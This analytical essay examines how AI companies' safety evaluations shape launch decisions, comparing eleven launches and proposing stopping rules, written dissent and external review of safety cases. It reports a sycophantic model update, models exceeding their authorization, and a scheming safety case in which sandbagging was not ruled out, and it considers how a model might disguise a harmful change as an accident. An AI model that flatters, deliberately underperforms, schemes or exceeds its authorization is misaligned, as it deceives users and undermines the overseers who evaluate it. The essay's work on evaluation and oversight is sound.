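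Mills's story relies on two dozen people, a small number for two large companies. Some of them may work elsewhere, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. "Many employees" could therefore mean a tenth of the technical staff or most of it. But in their replies, neither company disputed that the debate was happening. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a delay in the first stage of training for a recent model.

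Some leaders at both companies also favored caution. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Sam Altman had praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits across the industry. Even after a launch was canceled, several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, and people who knew what releasing these models would mean feared that executives would put profits first.

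Anthropic's spokesperson also objected to one of the remedies: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The summer's incidents support this. Reserving a model for staff would prevent misuse by customers, but the model would still write the company's code and help train its successors, with fewer outsiders watching. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

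## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eleven AI launches between 2022 and 2026 can be compared on four questions: who had to be persuaded, whether a bad result could have stopped the launch, what the evaluation changed, and who was accountable for the decision.

| Launch | Who had to be persuaded | Could a result have stopped it? | What the evaluation changed before release | Who answered for the decision |
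|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India (2022) | Nobody until afterwards | No, the safety board reviewed it later | Nothing | OpenAI's chief executive, in part and briefly |
| Bard (2023) | Google's senior leaders | Doubtful, since reviewers were not supposed to recommend it | Perhaps the list of risks | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Executives and the Safety Advisory Group | Yes, OpenAI would have launched an older version | Nothing in the text version; new protections for voice | The question never arose |
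| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Whoever approved the update | Not for sycophancy | Nothing | OpenAI as a company |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Two named executives | It could require stronger protections | Stronger protections | The same two, on paper |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Two named executives | On paper, but the main survey had no passing mark | Little | The same two, on paper |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (2026) | Unknown | On paper | Nothing known | A spokesperson |
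| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Presumably Anthropic's executives | No known rule | Only selected organizations got access | Anthropic as a company |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's leadership | It could require stronger protections | Pauses, tighter security, limited access | OpenAI's leadership, on paper |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | People planning an October launch | Yes, but with no published passing score | OpenAI canceled the release | Nobody by name |
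| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's leadership | Yes, but with no published passing score | A second layer of biological safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on paper |

In six of the eleven cases, the evaluation visibly changed the product or the launch, and five of those six date from May 2025 or later. Companies may have become more careful, but their models also became more dangerous, so even equally careful companies would have had more bad results to act on.

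In all six cases, the company also had a fairly easy alternative, such as an older model to sell, safeguards that were nearly ready, or a small group of trusted customers. No company in the table gave up a model when it had nothing else to offer. But having an alternative isn't enough by itself. In April 2025, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though it had the previous version running.

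### Confidence, disputes and accountability

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of an evaluation building confidence, because OpenAI used the model's score of zero to reassure customers weeks before the public saw the worse British result. Claude Opus 4 is the weakest example of this, since its results left Anthropic less sure that the model was safe.

GPT-6.1 is the best example of an evaluation settling a dispute, because bad scores gave people who wanted to launch a reason to give way. Bard fits this pattern least. A manager removed the reviewers' recommendation from the document, so the dispute was not settled by better evidence, and it later came out in the press. The April 2025 update is more troubling than either, because the usage figures ended the argument but had almost no bearing on whether the model was flattering people.

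The Nimrod is the clearest example of accountability, because the inquiry could establish who had signed what, and it criticized individuals as well as organizations. Bing is the weakest example, because Microsoft at first gave the wrong answer about which model it had run. The AI companies' policies mostly specify which office approves a launch, but none of the eleven cases shows an executive having to answer for a harmful approval as the Nimrod's project leader did.

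### What people inside technology companies report

Interviews with staff give some idea of whether these launches are typical. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people who worked on ethics at large technology companies in California. The interviewees felt pressure to design reviews that would not hurt the company's profits. One research leader said that if a review seemed like a useless obstacle, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Metcalf and colleagues warned that ethics work could become "a performance of procedure".

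*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) is based on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on responsible AI, and about 40 hours of observation at industry events. Its researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

The interviewees mostly found product teams friendly, but conflicts arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when changes were hardest to make. Reviews at the design stage went better. Engineers who were offered tools for measuring fairness wanted to know what score they needed: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Jen Gennai reportedly gave her Google reviewers the same two numbers before they assessed Bard.

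One interviewee had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing its users down, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. OpenAI's expert testers faced a similar burden of proof in April 2025, which suggests that the sycophantic update resulted from a common practice at technology companies.

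These studies have important limits. They concern fairness and similar issues more than catastrophic risks, and both began before ChatGPT. Most reviewers in the 2023 study could not require changes, whereas safety frameworks have since given reviewers at the leading AI developers a formal place in the launch process. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk to the researchers, but the people most afraid of their employers probably refused.

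For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Those who worked in industry evaluated their companies' deployed systems using red-teaming, product usage records and user feedback rather than published benchmarks.

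Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The others had left theirs unchanged since publication and had no plans to revise them, because updating takes time and money and they often didn't know whether anyone used the benchmark. One thought companies developed and publicized safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

If this is common, a published benchmark score may mainly reassure outsiders while the company bases its decisions on something else. But five people is a small sample, and Li and colleagues found them mostly through their own professional networks. The participants also worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, and tests of hacking ability may be different. OpenAI did use ExploitBench to judge Astra, and updated it for that purpose.

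### Do the published reports support their conclusions?

In 2025, a critic reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and argued that the reports mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. The critic's main complaint was that the companies published test results, many of them high, without explaining why they still considered the model safe or what result would have changed their minds.

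OpenAI's report on o3 gave results from four biology tests. OpenAI said o3 was close to saturating one, and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat human experts. The company still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold. Google DeepMind gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro from six multiple-choice tests on biological and similar weapons, with no human scores for comparison.

The critic also thought that companies' tests often failed to show everything their models could do. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated the result to allow several attempts. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, outside researchers raised a model's score from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model was not dangerous, but its test could not support that conclusion. The critic admitted to choosing these examples selectively,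 because companies disclose too little for a systematic analysis.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers had published about seven models or products and found another omission. Most developers reported either what a model could do without its safeguards or how well the safeguards worked, but not both.

To show why both matter, they gave four models questions on potentially dangerous chemistry, then turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a weapon. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Reporting only the knowledge scores would have made the two models look equally risky.

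This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to rate GPT-4o's biological and chemical danger low, since building a weapon takes much more than knowing chemistry. Bowen and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and their risk thresholds arbitrary.

Some reports have improved since 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave the scores at which a rule-out would become doubtful, and the company's risk reports set out an argument that others can challenge. This was useful because METR could find the weak steps when it reviewed them. OpenAI's explanation of why it canceled GPT-6.1 was a step backwards because it gave no scores.

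### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't observe what a company's executives would have done with a different test result. They also usually can't see what staff believed before the test or how a report changed between drafts. Nor can they usually see which problems a team fixed before anyone tested the model, so if deterrence works well, they miss most of its benefits.

Companies also rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues noted. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, Axios wrote that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Developers may have done this earlier without announcing it.

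Leaks also bias which reviews the public hears about. Suppose that, out of 100 launch reviews, ten go badly and ten lead the company to drop or change a model. If employees leak half of the bad ones and the company announces a fifth of the good ones, the public will hear about five failures and two successes, although both were equally common. The 80 uneventful reviews will attract hardly any attention. The bias could go the other way at a company that announces its cancellations and whose staff rarely leak.

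The companies in the table are not a representative sample either. OpenAI and Anthropic account for eight of the eleven launches, largely because they publish more than most developers and have employees who talk to reporters. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers are missing, but their absence is not evidence of how well or badly they test. The cases can therefore illustrate how evaluations succeed and fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often each happens.

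### When reassurance and safety part ways

An evaluation can make people more confident without making the launch safer. The cases suggest five conditions under which this becomes likely.

A fixed launch date leaves no time to investigate an ambiguous test result, but the test can still reach the right conclusion. OpenAI's probably did about severe harm from GPT-4o, even though the launch date was fixed.

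No one set in advance which evaluation result would stop a release. Without a published passing score, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was honest enough to release or whether OpenAI had lowered its standard after canceling GPT-6.1.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highly on Anthropic's automated research tests, but those tests were saturated, and the conclusion rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

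The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case of a company weighing evidence in one direction. Rechecking only the bad results has a similar effect. Suppose that one in ten models is dangerous, and that 90% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones pass a test. A model that passes then has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous. If staff recheck every failure and change half of them to passes, regardless of whether the model is safe, the chance rises to 7.6%. Anthropic's follow-up to its survey carried this risk because it covered only the worrying answers.

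Executives at every company in the table can overrule their reviewers, including the OpenAI executives who accepted the researchers' objections to GPT-6.1. At Google, the reviewers could not stop Bard, and the leaders who could may never have read their recommendation. The danger is greatest when executives can overrule reviewers in a way that has no consequences for them and leaves no record.

One-sided weighing is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. A company can postpone a date or build a harder test, but neither will help if it explains away every bad result.

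### Stopping rules and predictions

The most obvious remedy is to write down, before testing, which result would stop or change the launch. After reviewing past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Unsafe at any AUC* that letting people raise concerns is not enough. They say an organization also has to agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that it doesn't reargue them each time.

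Their best example comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. Managers agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that may be down 0.1% of the time, for example, can fail for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up that budget, new features have to wait. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

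Error budgets suit websites because outages are common, easy to measure and bad for business. Catastrophes caused by AI would be rare and hard to measure, so a developer can't base an error budget on counting them. But a developer could set a budget for lesser failures. OpenAI already counts how often the models it uses for its own programming work seriously exceed their authorization. It could promise to restrict any model that does so more than a stated number of times per 10,000 tasks.

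There is little direct evidence on how well stopping rules work for AI launches, and the cases are mixed. Anthropic's rule led it to apply safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as if the model were dangerous. But the company replaced its rules for more capable models when those rules were about to become very burdensome, and NASA waived its launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters six times in a row.

OpenAI also changed its rules in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the dangers that its framework tracks. Persuasion was the only danger that OpenAI had not rated low for GPT-4o. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change "strikes me as a mistake". An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service and that it was hard to test before release. Dropping a test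 that doesn't work is honest, but it leaves the company without a rule for that danger.

A stopping rule is a formality if no plausible model could trigger it. The rule for Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.5 was so lenient that it was nearly a formality.

Recording predictions would help expose this. Before a test, staff could write down what score they expect and how likely they think the model is to be dangerous, then estimate the danger again afterwards. If the second estimate hardly differs from the first over a dozen launches, staff are learning little from the tests. OpenAI came closest to this with its forecast of Astra's violations in real use. Predictions can also become a formality if staff make them vague or nobody goes back to check them.

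### Written dissent that requires an answer

Another remedy would let anyone object to a launch in writing and require the executive who approves the launch to answer in writing. Before the Challenger launch, a page listing the engineers' objections might have reached the senior officials who later said they had never heard of those objections. Under the same rule, Google's leaders would still have seen the reviewers' recommendation on Bard, even if Gennai disagreed with it.

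Published safety frameworks do not always give someone the job of challenging management about risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon at 10% on whether it had designated people to advise and challenge management. Under Amazon's framework, senior leaders review the test results and decide whether to launch, but it is not clear who may challenge them. The score covers only the published document, so people at Amazon may still object in practice.

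The evidence for formal dissent is mixed. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which assigning someone to play devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent wasn't sincere or the others saw it as a formality. So a company would do better to protect people who really disagree than to appoint an official skeptic.

Protection matters because dissent can be risky. One interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel products and felt unprotected. Putting an objection in writing could make dissent riskier. It would also create a document that might later appear in a lawsuit, so company lawyers may discourage it.

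Written dissent could easily turn into a ritual in which executives answer every objection with "noted" or "we accept the risk". A better rule would require the executive to say which part of the objection is wrong, or what evidence would change the decision, and the board would receive both the objection and the reply. A determined executive could still go ahead, but would find it much harder to claim later that everyone had agreed.

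### Outside review of safety cases

The third remedy is to have outsiders attack the company's argument. Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried this on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, well enough to cause severe harm. The argument had two parts:

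1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert.
2. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that matters for a launch, that the model would lack these abilities in real use. Google DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

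The reviewers used real accidents to dispute the first part. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks.

This is a good objection, but the examples are not equally strong. The reviewers defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths, among other measures, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of that definition. Both events were also accidents. They show that one bad change can do enormous damage. A misaligned model might be able to make such a change look like a mistake, but the examples don't show how likely it would be to avoid detection.

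Some of the most useful findings were simpler. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. It said the case covered internal deployment, but not whether that meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on Gemini 2.5 Pro's release or whether it was only a research exercise. If it was research, judging it by the standards of a launch decision was rather harsh.

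The review is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in a safety case even with little help from the company, but not that finding them makes a model safer. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but Barrett and colleagues do not report any change to the model, the safeguards or the release. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a new layer of defense within weeks, so testing a model directly may produce fixes faster than criticizing its safety case.

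Reviews also take time. Four person-months is roughly 80 working days, so six people working full-time would need about 13 working days for one round of comments, even if they could divide the work perfectly and not counting the company's time to respond. A developer could fit this into a launch schedule if it planned ahead, but not into the week that OpenAI allowed for testing GPT-4o.

Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case can become a "compliance deliverable", as the Nimrod's did. Outside review doesn't remove this danger, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case showed. But the six reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and wrote three full arguments against Google DeepMind's conclusion. A reviewer who has to do this can't simply confirm that the paperwork is complete. The company can still ignore the result, so the person who approves the launch should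 receive the reviewers' unanswered objections before deciding, rather than in a paper that appears after the model is in use.
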